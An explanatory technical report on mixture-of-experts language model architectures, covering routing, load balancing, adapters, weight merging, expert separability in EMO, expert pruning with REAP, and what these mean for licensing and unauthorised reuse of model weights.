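# Security implications of modular and sparse neural network architectures

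## What makes a network modular, sparse or reusable

A neural network is modular when people can remove, replace or switch off some of its parts as units. It is sparse when it uses only a small share of itself for any one input. Many of the largest language models of 2026 have both properties to some degree, because building from parts makes a big model cheaper to train, run and adapt. But if a developer can swap a part, someone else may be able to cut it out, move it to another model or recombine it against the developer's wishes. The developer may also be able to control who gets which capability by removing parts before release. The extent of both the risk and the benefit depends on how the parts fit together.

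### From tokens to experts

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the vectors using its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. A copy of the weights, together with the code to run them, is a complete copy of the model.

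In each layer, attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately by expanding it, applying a simple nonlinear function and shrinking it again. In Mistral 7B, a small model, the vector expands from 4,096 numbers to 14,336 and then shrinks back to 4,096 (Deng, 2026, *From Mixtral to Kimi K3*). In a dense model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network, so widening it increases the computation needed for every token.

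A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many parallel feed-forward networks in some or all of its layers, where a dense model has one. These are the experts. A small learned component, the router, multiplies the token's vector $x$ by its own weight matrix and gets one score $r_i$ for each expert. It keeps the $k$ highest scores and discards the rest. The softmax function turns the surviving scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The chosen experts each process $x$, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to their shares. Some designs also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router picks and whose outputs the layer adds at full strength. With $K$ for the set of chosen experts and $n_s$ for the number of shared ones, the layer's output is

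$$y=\sum_{i\in K} g_i\,E_i(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{n_s}E^{(s)}_j(x),\qquad g_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{m\in K}e^{r_m}}.$$

In this example, a layer has four experts, $k=2$, no shared experts, and two-dimensional vectors. The router gives one token the scores below.

| Expert | Score | Softmax over all four | Share among the chosen two | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.27 | (0, 3) |
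| 2 | −1.0 | 0.03 | none | not computed |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.73 | (2, −1) |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.09 | none | not computed |

The layer picks experts 3 and 1 and returns 0.73 × (2, −1) + 0.27 × (0, 3), which is (1.46, 0.08). A shared expert with the output (0.5, 0.5) would change that to (1.96, 0.58). Some designs pick the experts before applying softmax, and others pick them after. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) picks first, as in this example. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) applies softmax to all the scores and then picks, which would make the two shares in the example 0.64 and 0.24 and the result about 12 per cent shorter.

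If someone deleted expert 3, the same router would send this token to experts 1 and 4, and the layer would still return a vector. This makes expert pruning, which deletes whole experts to make a model smaller, very easy to attempt, regardless of how it affects the quality of the answers.

Every MoE layer has its own router and experts. Deng points out that expert 7 in one layer is unrelated to expert 7 in the next. The experts' roles emerge in training and may not match labels such as "Python" or "history".

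### Total and active parameters

An MoE model's total parameters are all the weights it stores, and its active parameters are the smaller number it uses for one token. Jiang and colleagues describe Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones. The total is less than the 56 billion implied by the name because each layer has eight feed-forward networks but only one set of attention weights.

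The model's parameter counts can be calculated from the dimensions in the paper. Each expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336, or about 176 million weights. Eight experts in each of 32 layers have 45.1 billion weights, and the rest of the model has roughly 1.6 billion, for a total of about 46.7 billion. Each token uses two experts per layer, or 11.3 billion weights, plus the same 1.6 billion, for a total of about 12.9 billion.

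About 96 per cent of Mixtral's weights are in experts that someone could delete one at a time. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) gives a similar figure, roughly 97 per cent, for a 360-billion-parameter design at the AI developer Open Athena. The amount of computation depends on the number of active parameters, but the memory required depends on the total, since any expert may be used for the next token. Anyone who wants to run a large MoE on modest hardware therefore has a benign reason to remove experts.

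### Why training spreads tokens over experts

Without a balancing mechanism, routers send most tokens to a few experts. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) explains that only those experts then receive gradients, the signals by which training adjusts weights, so the rest hardly learn. Uneven routing also slows large models, because their experts sit on different processors and an overloaded expert holds up the others. The Open Athena run limited how many tokens each expert could take, and Wojdyla reports that it dropped 3.4 per cent of token-to-expert assignments.

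The standard remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that developers add to the training objective:

$$L_{\text{LB}}=n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i.$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts the router chooses from, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and a perfectly even load, the penalty is 1. If one expert has 70 per cent on both measures and the others have 10 per cent each, it is 2.08, and if one expert takes everything, it is 4. Training lowers the penalty and so evens out the load, but it is difficult to decide how heavily to weight the penalty. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that a stronger penalty can harm the main task where balance and specialisation conflict.

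Many recent models avoid the conflict by adding a bias to each expert's score before the router chooses. In the example above, a bias of −1.5 on expert 1 would cut its score to −0.5, and expert 4 would take its place. After each batch of text, the training code lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of idle ones. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a version in which the bias affects only which experts the router picks, while their contributions to the output still depend on the original scores. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that its Kimi K3 model derives the allocation directly from the distribution of router scores, so there is no update rate to tune. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining a bias with a small balancing loss and shrinking the bias updates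 late in training, when routing at large scale can become unstable.

These choices also affect how distinct the experts become. A router scores each expert by comparing the token with a vector for that expert. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) reports that the load-balancing loss made these vectors nearly three times more similar to one another than the bias method did, though similar vectors do not prove that the experts are interchangeable. Wang and colleagues ran into a related problem. When they computed the loss over only a few documents at a time, it pushed the tokens of a single document across many experts, which works against having a small group of experts cover a subject. They instead computed it over a larger and more varied set of documents.

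### From 8 experts to 896

Mixtral's router selects 2 of 8 experts in each layer. Kimi K3's selects 16 of 896, and two shared experts also process every token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 384 experts for an intermediate model, the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). The table adds two other models from 2026. The figures for Mistral Small 4 come from Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, and those for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash come from DeepSeek (2026) and a copy of the model card, AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*.

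| Model | Experts per layer | Picked per token | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 8 | 2 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 384 | 8 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 (2026) | 128 | 4 | 119 billion | 6.5 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 896 | 16 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (2026) | 384, plus 1 shared | 6 | 552 billion | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output | 1.4% and 2.9% |

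K3 has the most experts per layer in the range, but that many is not yet the norm, since DeepSeek's later model has fewer than half as many. The two large open releases of October 2026 are about as sparse as the others. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active ones. Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reports 1 trillion total and 52 billion active. Developers still differ on whether to use shared experts, with two in K3 and none in Beam.

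Experts have also become much smaller and more numerous. Mixtral has 256 experts of 176 million weights each. K3 has more than 82,000 across its 92 MoE layers, each with about 33 million weights based on its published dimensions. The router can choose among 28 pairs of experts in each Mixtral layer and about $7\times10^{33}$ sets of 16 in each K3 layer. Anyone trying to isolate the experts behind one skill can therefore work with far smaller units than in 2023, but has to search through far more of them.

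### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common kind, developers add the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, to the output path of a large weight matrix $W$, so the layer computes $(W+BA)x$ instead of $Wx$. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix and an inner width of 16, $B$ and $A$ together have about 295,000 weights, about 0.5% of the 58.7 million in $W$. People can share an adapter as a small file, remove it to restore the original behaviour, or permanently add $BA$ to $W$, after which the adapter is no longer a separate part. An adapter does nothing by itself because it is a correction to a particular $W$.

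Another way to adapt an MoE model with little compute is to retrain some of its experts and freeze the rest. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) tested this on Kimi-VL, a model that handles images and text, retraining between 301 and 560 experts for each of mathematics, medicine and satellite imagery. Mean accuracy was 48.0 per cent, against 47.4 for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on all the weights and 45.0 for retraining randomly chosen experts with the same training budget. The 0.6-point lead over full fine-tuning is too small to rely on. The 3-point lead over random selection is better evidence that the choice of experts matters, though the retrained experts still ran as part of the whole model.

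### Weight merging

Merging combines the weights of several models into one by arithmetic, with no further training. The simplest way is to average them number by number. A common variant starts from a base model with weights $\theta_0$ and two fine-tuned descendants, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and adds up what each descendant learned:

$$\theta=\theta_0+\lambda_1(\theta_1-\theta_0)+\lambda_2(\theta_2-\theta_0).$$

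The factors $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much of each change to keep. The models must have the same shape and usually a common ancestor, because two networks that start training from different random weights store similar skills in different places. This kind of merging works on dense models without modules, and it mixes the parents' contributions in the same weights. Some developers keep the contributions separate instead. Wang and colleagues cite projects that train separate experts on different kinds of data and then assemble them into one MoE model.

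### Sparse, modular and open are different things

Descriptions of current models often conflate three properties, each of which can occur without the other two. A model is sparse if it uses few of its weights per token, modular if people can handle its parts as units, and open if people other than its developer have the weights.

An ordinary MoE model is sparse, and its experts are modules in the minimal sense that anyone with the model file can delete them. Yet when Wang and colleagues kept only the most relevant quarter of the experts in a standard MoE, its scores on academic subject tests fell by about 10 percentage points. The model lacks separability, which is the ability of a module or set of modules to do a task when the other modules of the same kind are removed. Separability is a matter of degree and can't be inferred from the number of experts.

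A dense model with adapters is modular but not sparse. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) documents an open-weight dense model, in which every token uses all of the language network. Someone could still train one adapter for contract law and another for medical notes, and switch between them. The adapters would depend entirely on the base model.

Only people who hold a modular model's weights can separate its parts, so releasing the weights lets more people do this. If a company trains a model whose groups of experts work alone, but offers it only through a website and a programming interface, the company can split the model. Its customers cannot, and they may not even know that it has parts. *Life After Llama* records that Meta disclosed neither the parameter count nor the architecture of Muse Spark while it was available only as a hosted service. Once an open-weight version was released, anyone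 could download all 816 billion parameters and, Meta says, run them on two desktop computers.

### What each level of access allows

A person with query access can send prompts and read the answers. They can train another model to imitate those answers, which is called distillation, but they cannot delete, move or merge parts of the original model. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning through an interface, which lets customers train a module that stays on the host's machines.

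Access to the router's choices adds a record of which experts handled each token. For K3 that would be 1,472 choices per token, 16 in each of 92 layers. An owner might give such a log to an auditor. An intruder might in principle reconstruct one from the traffic inside a data centre, because a large MoE sends each token to the processors that hold its chosen experts. The log would give someone without the weights a fair idea of which experts to cut, though they would be unable to cut them. Wang and colleagues use two methods to find the experts for a subject. The simpler one averages the router's probabilities over some sample text and ranks the experts, and a single worked example was enough.

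Anyone with the full weights can run the model unobserved, log its routing, train adapters, merge it with a related model, delete experts, and remove safeguards that depend on the weights staying unchanged. Small groups already do some of this. AutoTrust AI Lab's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 4E* is an earlier DeepSeek model modified to use four experts per token instead of six. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 162B* documents another version of that model, whose maker measured which experts mattered on real prompts and deleted the less useful ones. The owner of a hosted model can change the rules or close an account, but nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them.

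### What makes reuse unauthorised

Pruning a model, moving its parts, merging it and retraining it are all forms of reuse. Reuse is unauthorised when it breaks the owner's licence or access rules, whichever operation is used. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash under the MIT License, which allows almost any use, so a person may delete half its experts and sell the result. According to besthub.dev, the licence of another Chinese model, MiniMax M2.7, allows modification only for certain purposes, such as personal development and non-profit research. Deleting half of M2.7's experts in order to sell the result would therefore breach its licence.

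Permission can also depend on who uses the model. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets anyone modify, merge, fine-tune and sell it, except that a company that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than 20 million US dollars over twelve months, must sign a separate agreement before using K3 or anything derived from it commercially. The same pruned copy of K3 may therefore be authorised for a hobbyist but not for a large hosting company. Purely internal use is exempt, whatever the company's size. These terms are stricter than those for K2, for which Moonshot AI had added only a requirement that very large products display the model's name.

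Access rules can be stricter than licences. The data company Databricks serves Kimi models to its customers on the condition that they do not use the models, or their output, to build or distil a competing one. Some drafters want similar restrictions in licences for downloadable weights. *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes a draft that would count a distilled model as a derivative of the original even if its maker used only the original's output. Under such a clause, someone who never had a model's weights could still be reusing the model without permission.

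## Separability: whether a group of experts can work alone

To measure separability, someone deletes all but a chosen set of experts, runs what remains on a task, and compares the score with that of the whole model. With $A_D(S)$ for the accuracy on subject $D$ when only the experts in set $S$ remain, the loss is

$$\Delta_D(S)=A_D(\text{all})-A_D(S).$$

A model is highly separable for a subject if a small set of its experts, working alone, gives a small loss on that subject. A finding of high separability applies only to the set and task tested, since experts that do arithmetic well by themselves may be useless for law.

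Neither specialisation nor frequency of use establishes separability, though people often infer it from them because they are easier to observe. An expert is specialised if it responds mainly to one kind of input. Its frequency of use is the share of tokens it processes, or the share of the router's total weight it receives. An expert that handles only the closing brackets of equations is highly specialised, but it could not do mathematics alone. An expert that processes almost every "the" is used constantly, but it may contain no knowledge of any subject.

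*OLMoE* (2024), which documents an open model with 64 experts per layer, measures specialisation as the share of a subject's tokens that the router sends to an expert. Deleting an expert whose share is zero does no harm in that subject, but deleting experts with small shares may. For each token, OLMoE picks 8 experts in each of 16 layers, making 128 choices. If only the experts that receive 90 per cent of the choices for mathematics were kept, about 13 of the 128 choices for each mathematical token would fall on missing experts. The router would replace them with experts it had scored lower, and any errors would carry over into the following layers.

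Experts also depend on one another. Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Meets Synergy*, object that most selection methods rank experts one at a time. The best individual experts do not always make the best set. Two experts may do overlapping work, so that the model needs only one of them, or they may cancel out each other's errors, so that keeping only one is a mistake.

### What experts in ordinary models respond to

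Early studies found that the choice of expert depends more on word type and punctuation than on subject. Jiang and colleagues recorded which experts Mixtral picked for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and the distributions were very similar in all three layers they examined. Only a collection of synthetic mathematics problems differed slightly. Syntax had a clearer effect. The router often sent the word "self" in Python code to the same expert, and it sent indentation tokens to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports an even stronger pattern in another model, where particular tokens went to the same few experts regardless of the surrounding text.

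OLMoE's experts specialised by subject more than Mixtral's did. One expert in OLMoE's first layer processed nearly all the tokens from scientific papers, although ordinary web text was spread fairly evenly across experts. The same measurement on Mixtral gave results close to chance. *OLMoE* suggests that this is because Mixtral's experts began as identical copies of part of a dense model. If so, how much experts specialise depends partly on how the developer trained them.

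*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) explains how one router can sort tokens by both word and subject. The router gives tokens with similar vectors similar scores, so they go to similar experts. A token's vector depends mostly on the word itself in early layers and also reflects the context in later ones. When the researchers put the word "apple" in everyday text and in text about programming, the chosen experts overlapped heavily in the first layer of the model gpt-oss-20b and less in later layers. They attribute OpenMoE's different result to insufficient training.

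They also found that the experts a model uses to read a prompt do not predict the ones it uses to write the answer. Anyone who chooses which experts to keep by logging only prompts may therefore delete some that the model needs for its answers.

Frequency of use can be equally misleading. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied three MoE models on exam questions from nine subject areas. In the representative layers they list, a group of two to five experts, which they call a standing committee, received 30 to 70 per cent of the routing weight, whatever the subject. When they suppressed the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct answers fell from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, depending on the layer. In more than a third of cases, the model gave no answer.

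This is good evidence that some heavily used experts are necessary for every subject, but subjects may have less in common than it suggests. By default, the researchers recorded routing at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way regardless of subject. They also did not check whether suppressing the same number of randomly chosen experts would do as much damage.

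To find out what individual experts do, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, gave a language model the 20 passages in which each expert had its largest effect and asked for a one-sentence description. A second model then used the description to tell passages that activated the expert from passages that did not, and it did this well for most of the hundreds of experts tested. Most of the descriptions were of narrow tasks. For example, one expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another continues the wording of patents and legal documents. When the researchers tested a sample of experts on prompts written for other experts in the same layer, the router left the sampled experts out about 80 per cent of the time.

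Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached a different conclusion in *RouterInterp*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into features that people can describe. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would pick it and sorted their descriptions into about 50 topics. If an expert handled a single subject, all 20 features would fall into one topic. On average, an expert's features covered 11.3 topics in a layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a layer of OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 if the features were sorted at random. The experts were therefore somewhat coherent, but each covered many unrelated topics. The researchers think this may be efficient because unrelated topics rarely come up together and so interfere little with one another inside an expert.

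The two results are compatible if an expert has one strong effect and many weaker ones, since Herbst and colleagues studied the moments when an expert's effect is strongest and Lasy and colleagues studied what generally causes tokens to be routed to an expert. Either way, experts are hard to separate by subject. A subject involves many experts if each does a narrow task, and deleting an expert to remove one subject may damage another if experts cover unrelated topics.

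In the most recent study, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored individual neurons, the units that make up an expert's wide middle layer. A neuron's score combines how active it is, how large its output is and how much weight the router gives its expert. For each of nine kinds of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, they selected the highest-scoring 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer. Across six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent.

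Specialisation by subject therefore exists, but it doesn't follow the boundaries between experts. Some experts hold far more than their share of a subject's neurons, and the router tends to select them for that subject, but they also process text on other subjects. Only 28 to 40 per cent of the neurons selected for one kind of text were exclusive to it. Some of this sharing is between two formats of the same subject, such as multiple-choice and written mathematics. Even so, the sharing helps explain why an ordinary model can clearly select some experts more often than others and still perform badly when only those experts are kept.

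### How EMO trains experts to work in groups

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues released EMO, a model whose experts are designed to work in small groups as well as all together. Projects such as FlexOlmo train separate experts on named subjects, but EMO needs no subject labels. Because a document usually stays on one subject, EMO's training makes all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts.

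For a document of $T$ tokens, the router first gives every token $t$ a set of probabilities $p_t$ over the $n_r$ experts it can choose from. The training code averages these probabilities over the document and puts the $d$ highest-ranking experts in the pool:

$$\mathcal D=\operatorname{Top}_d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right).$$

It then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

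$$\hat p_t(i)=\frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal D}p_t(j)}\quad\text{for } i\in\mathcal D.$$

The router picks each token's $k$ experts from those that are left. If $d$ equals $n_r$, this is an ordinary MoE. If $d$ equals $k$, every token in the document has to use the same experts.

Here is an example with a three-token document, four experts, a pool of two and one expert per token.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Free choice | Choice within the pool |
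|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 3 | 3 |
| Token 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.08 | | |

The pool consists of experts 3 and 1. Token 3 would have gone to expert 2 but now goes to expert 3, with a rescaled weight of 0.35 / 0.45, or 0.78, so expert 3 learns from a token it would not otherwise have processed. An ordinary MoE can route all prepositions to one expert and all brackets to another. In EMO, the experts in a pool have to handle the prepositions, brackets and subject matter of their documents together, with help only from a shared expert.

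This training conflicts with the usual way of balancing the load. Suppose a processor computes the load-balancing loss on one document with a pool of 32 experts out of 127. Even if the router uses those 32 evenly and gives the others no probability, the loss is 127/32, or about 4, compared with 1 for an even load over all 127. The router can reduce the loss only by spreading the document's probability over more experts, which defeats the purpose of the pool. Over many documents with different pools, the router can use all the experts evenly while each document stays within its own pool.

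Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Demons in the Detail* that balancing expert use over a few text sequences weakens specialisation in ordinary MoE models. Training software usually computes the balancing loss separately on each processor, which may hold only a handful of sequences, often from one subject. When the researchers added up expert use across processors instead, the experts developed clear preferences for subjects. A model with 3.4 billion parameters also improved from 41.6 to 43.5 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

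They also tested whether the improvement came simply from counting more tokens. When they computed the loss on a small random sample of tokens from the whole batch, the model scored 43.4, almost as well as with the full count. The improvement therefore came from the variety of the text. Wang and colleagues found EMO's training unstable without this wider balancing.

The pool size also matters. With pools fixed at 32 experts, the model scored 36.6 on MMLU when it ran with 32 experts but only 33.6 with all 128. Wang and colleagues then chose the pool size at random for each document, from $k$ to $n_r$. This raised the score from 29.6 to 33.7 with 8 experts, to 37.0 with 32, and to 38.1 with all 128.

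### What a subset of EMO can do

The main experiment compared a model that used EMO's document pools with one that used ordinary routing. Both had 14 billion total parameters, 1 billion of them active, and 128 experts per layer, one of them shared. Each activated eight experts per token. Wang and colleagues trained both models on the same 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final phase. With all their experts in place, the models scored as follows.

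| Test | Ordinary MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Average of five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The researchers say that EMO matches the ordinary model, but it scores slightly lower on four of the five rows. The differences are small, and any one could be chance. However, EMO was behind on the same four rows when the researchers trained both designs on 130 billion tokens, so separability probably reduces general ability slightly.

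To test subsets of experts, the researchers grouped the MMLU questions into 16 subject areas and the MMLU-Pro questions into 13. For each area, they ranked the experts by average routing probability on sample questions, kept the highest-ranked in every layer and deleted the rest. Keeping 25 per cent of the experts lowered EMO's score by about 1 point, and keeping 12.5 per cent lowered it by about 3. The ordinary model lost about 10 and 15 points. Guessing scores 25 on MMLU, so a 15-point fall from 42.4 would leave the ordinary model barely above chance.

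The next table shows EMO's scores for each subset size, before and after fine-tuning on the same sample questions. The last column gives scores for a model that was trained ordinarily on 1 trillion tokens and used document pools only in the final phase of 50 billion tokens.

| Experts kept | MMLU | MMLU, fine-tuned | GSM8K | GSM8K, fine-tuned | MMLU, pools in final phase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
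| 128 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 12.0 | 27.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 11.0 | 27.1 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 41.7 | 11.7 | 27.5 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 40.1 | 12.2 | 28.3 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 37.3 | 6.9 | 23.3 | 32.1 |

After fine-tuning, 16 experts per layer did as well on GSM8K as all 128. Even after fine-tuning, the ordinary model's scores fell sharply as its subsets got smaller.

A single example was enough to choose a usable subset of EMO's experts, though in the standard set-up that example was a prompt containing five solved questions, or eight for GSM8K. When the examples were bare questions, choosing with five of them caused only a modest loss in performance. The selection method made little difference. EASY-EP, a more demanding method, helped the ordinary model when it kept many experts, but that model still broke down when it kept few. Random subsets of EMO's experts soon fell to the level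 of guessing as they shrank, so the selected subsets work because they contain the right experts.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers have to train for modularity and cannot recover it afterwards by choosing experts well. Their results support this for the two selection methods they tried, but they did not test methods like the one Lin and colleagues propose, which choose experts jointly. A better search might therefore find more usable subsets in ordinary models.

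The routing patterns suggest that EMO's subsets can work alone because its experts specialize by topic. When the researchers grouped tokens by which experts processed them, EMO's groups were topics such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews, while the ordinary model's were categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. They also compared expert use across 24 subject areas of web text, using a similarity score where 1 means identical use. Most pairs of areas scored above 0.6 in the ordinary model, but pairs typically scored below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers.

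EMO's subsets do worse on tasks without a clear subject. MMLU and MMLU-Pro each have an "other" category of miscellaneous questions, and subsets of 32 and 8 experts scored lower on it than models of the same size trained from scratch. The averages above leave this category out. EMO is also small by current standards. Kimi K3 has 200 times as many parameters and seven times as many experts per layer, and nobody has yet shown that document pools work at that scale.

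### What separability offers users and copiers

A subset needs much less memory than the whole model. EMO's total and active parameter counts imply roughly 3.6 billion weights for a subset of 32 experts per layer and a little under 2 billion for 16. At two bytes per weight, these subsets take up about 7 and 4 gigabytes, compared with 28 for the whole model, so they could run on an ordinary laptop instead of a large workstation. In the smaller trials with 130 billion training tokens, subsets of 32 and 8 experts did at least as well on the subject tests as models of the same sizes trained from scratch. A hospital with a licence and a modest computer could keep the medical experts and get a better model than it could train itself at that size.

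An unlicensed copier would get the same benefits. Wang and colleagues did not study theft or licence breaches, but anyone with the weights can follow their method without the owner's help. Herbst and colleagues warn that research on what experts do could similarly help malicious users extract particular capabilities.

Separability makes a copy of a model cheaper to run and easier to hide, and it makes an incomplete copy more useful. It doesn't make the weights easier to obtain, and a copier who has all of them can already run the whole model on large enough hardware. An intruder who took only a quarter of an ordinary model's experts would have a badly damaged model, but a quarter of EMO's experts, if they were the right ones, would be nearly as good as the whole for one subject. Logs of the router's choices deserve more protection when a model is separable, because they can show which experts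 to take.

The owner can use the same property to limit what others receive by releasing or hosting only some groups of experts. Wang and colleagues suggest leaving experts associated with gambling or adult content out of products for children, and giving access to specialised biomedical knowledge only under certain conditions. They did not test either idea. Their experiments show that a subset keeps its ability in its own subject, but not that it loses its ability in others. A mathematics subset still has the original attention weights and the shared expert, so it may be able to answer questions about biology.

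An owner also cannot rely on an ordinary model staying hard to split. The model that used document pools only in about the last 5 per cent of its training lost 3.5 points on MMLU when it kept a quarter of its experts, while the ordinary model lost about 10. Someone with the weights of an ordinary MoE, a large collection of documents and enough computing power might therefore be able to make the model partly separable.

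## Pruning: making a smaller model by deleting experts

Most people who delete experts want a smaller model that still does most of what the original did, rather than a model that isolates one subject.

Pruning a layer means deleting the weight matrices of the unwanted experts and the matching rows of the router's matrix. This saves memory but not computation, since, as Zhou and colleagues point out, each token still passes through the same number of experts of the same width. The procedure requires no training, and the hard part is deciding which experts to delete.

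### How people rank experts

Most methods begin with calibration, in which the person pruning the model runs sample text through it and records what each expert does. The simplest rule is to count how many tokens the router sends to each expert and delete the experts with the lowest counts. But the counts don't measure how much an expert changes each token, so this rule may delete experts that change their tokens a great deal and keep others that have little effect.

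Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, propose a score that measures the size of an expert's contribution. If $X_j$ is the set of calibration tokens that the router sends to expert $j$, the score is

$$S_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j} g_j(x)\,\lVert E_j(x)\rVert .$$

Here $g_j(x)$ is the gate weight by which the layer multiplies the expert's output, and $\lVert E_j(x)\rVert$ is the length of the output vector. REAP (router-weighted expert activation pruning) deletes the experts with the lowest scores in each layer.

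For example, suppose a layer has four experts and uses two for each token, and the calibration text is ten tokens long. Six tokens go to experts 1 and 2, three go to experts 1 and 4, and one goes to experts 3 and 2. For simplicity, each expert's gate weight and output size stay the same for every token it processes.

| Expert | Tokens | Gate weight | Output size | REAP score | Output sizes added up |
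|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 | 45 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 9 |

If one expert must be deleted, the counting rule picks expert 3 and REAP picks expert 2. Deleting expert 3 removes a contribution of size 8 from one token, while deleting expert 2 removes a contribution of 0.4 from each of seven tokens, or 2.8 in total. The last column shows another published rule, expert activation norm (EAN), which adds up output sizes, ignores gate weights, and would delete expert 4.

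Deleting an expert causes error both because its contribution is lost and because the router substitutes an expert it had scored lower. Lasby and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most the deleted expert's gate weight times the combined output sizes of the deleted expert and its replacement. The replacement differs from token to token, so nobody can rank experts in advance by its output size. REAP therefore minimises the measurable part of the bound, which is the deleted expert's gate weight times its own output size.

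Dividing by the number of tokens takes frequency out of the score, so expert 3 in the example ranks first even though it processed only one token. Lasby and colleagues intended this to protect seldom-needed specialists, but it works only if the calibration text includes the tokens those specialists are for. Cerebras' *REAP* (2025), a plain-language account from the chip company where most of the researchers work, is therefore not quite accurate when it describes the method as finding experts that are both rarely used and unimportant when used.

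### Why delete experts instead of merging them

The alternative to deleting experts is to combine several in a layer into one. Lasby and colleagues argue that combining does more harm than deleting, at least when the model has to write text instead of picking an answer from a list, even though combining keeps something of each expert.

For any token that uses experts $i$ and $j$, their joint contribution to the layer's output is

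$$g_iE_i+g_jE_j=(g_i+g_j)\bigl(rE_i+(1-r)E_j\bigr),\qquad r=\frac{g_i}{g_i+g_j}.$$

The ratio $r$ changes from token to token. Cerebras gives the example of a router that mixes two experts 70/30 for one token and 40/60 for the next. A merged expert has one fixed mixture for both tokens. The best choice is 55/45, which is off by 15 percentage points each time. In general, the smallest error that merging can achieve is roughly

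$$\mathbb E\bigl[(g_i+g_j)^2\bigr]\cdot\operatorname{Var}(r)\cdot\mathbb E\lVert E_i-E_j\rVert^2 .$$

Merging two experts adds no error only if the router always mixes them in the same proportion or they do the same thing. Deleting expert $j$ adds no error on tokens that would not have used it, and the router can still set the weight of each remaining expert separately. The disadvantage of merging should be greatest in models with many small experts, where the router varies its mixtures most.

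Lasby and colleagues acknowledge that neither method is better in every case, and the derivation has two weak points. It treats averaging two experts' weights as equivalent to averaging their outputs, which is true only for linear functions. It also covers only merging methods that add the two gate weights together.

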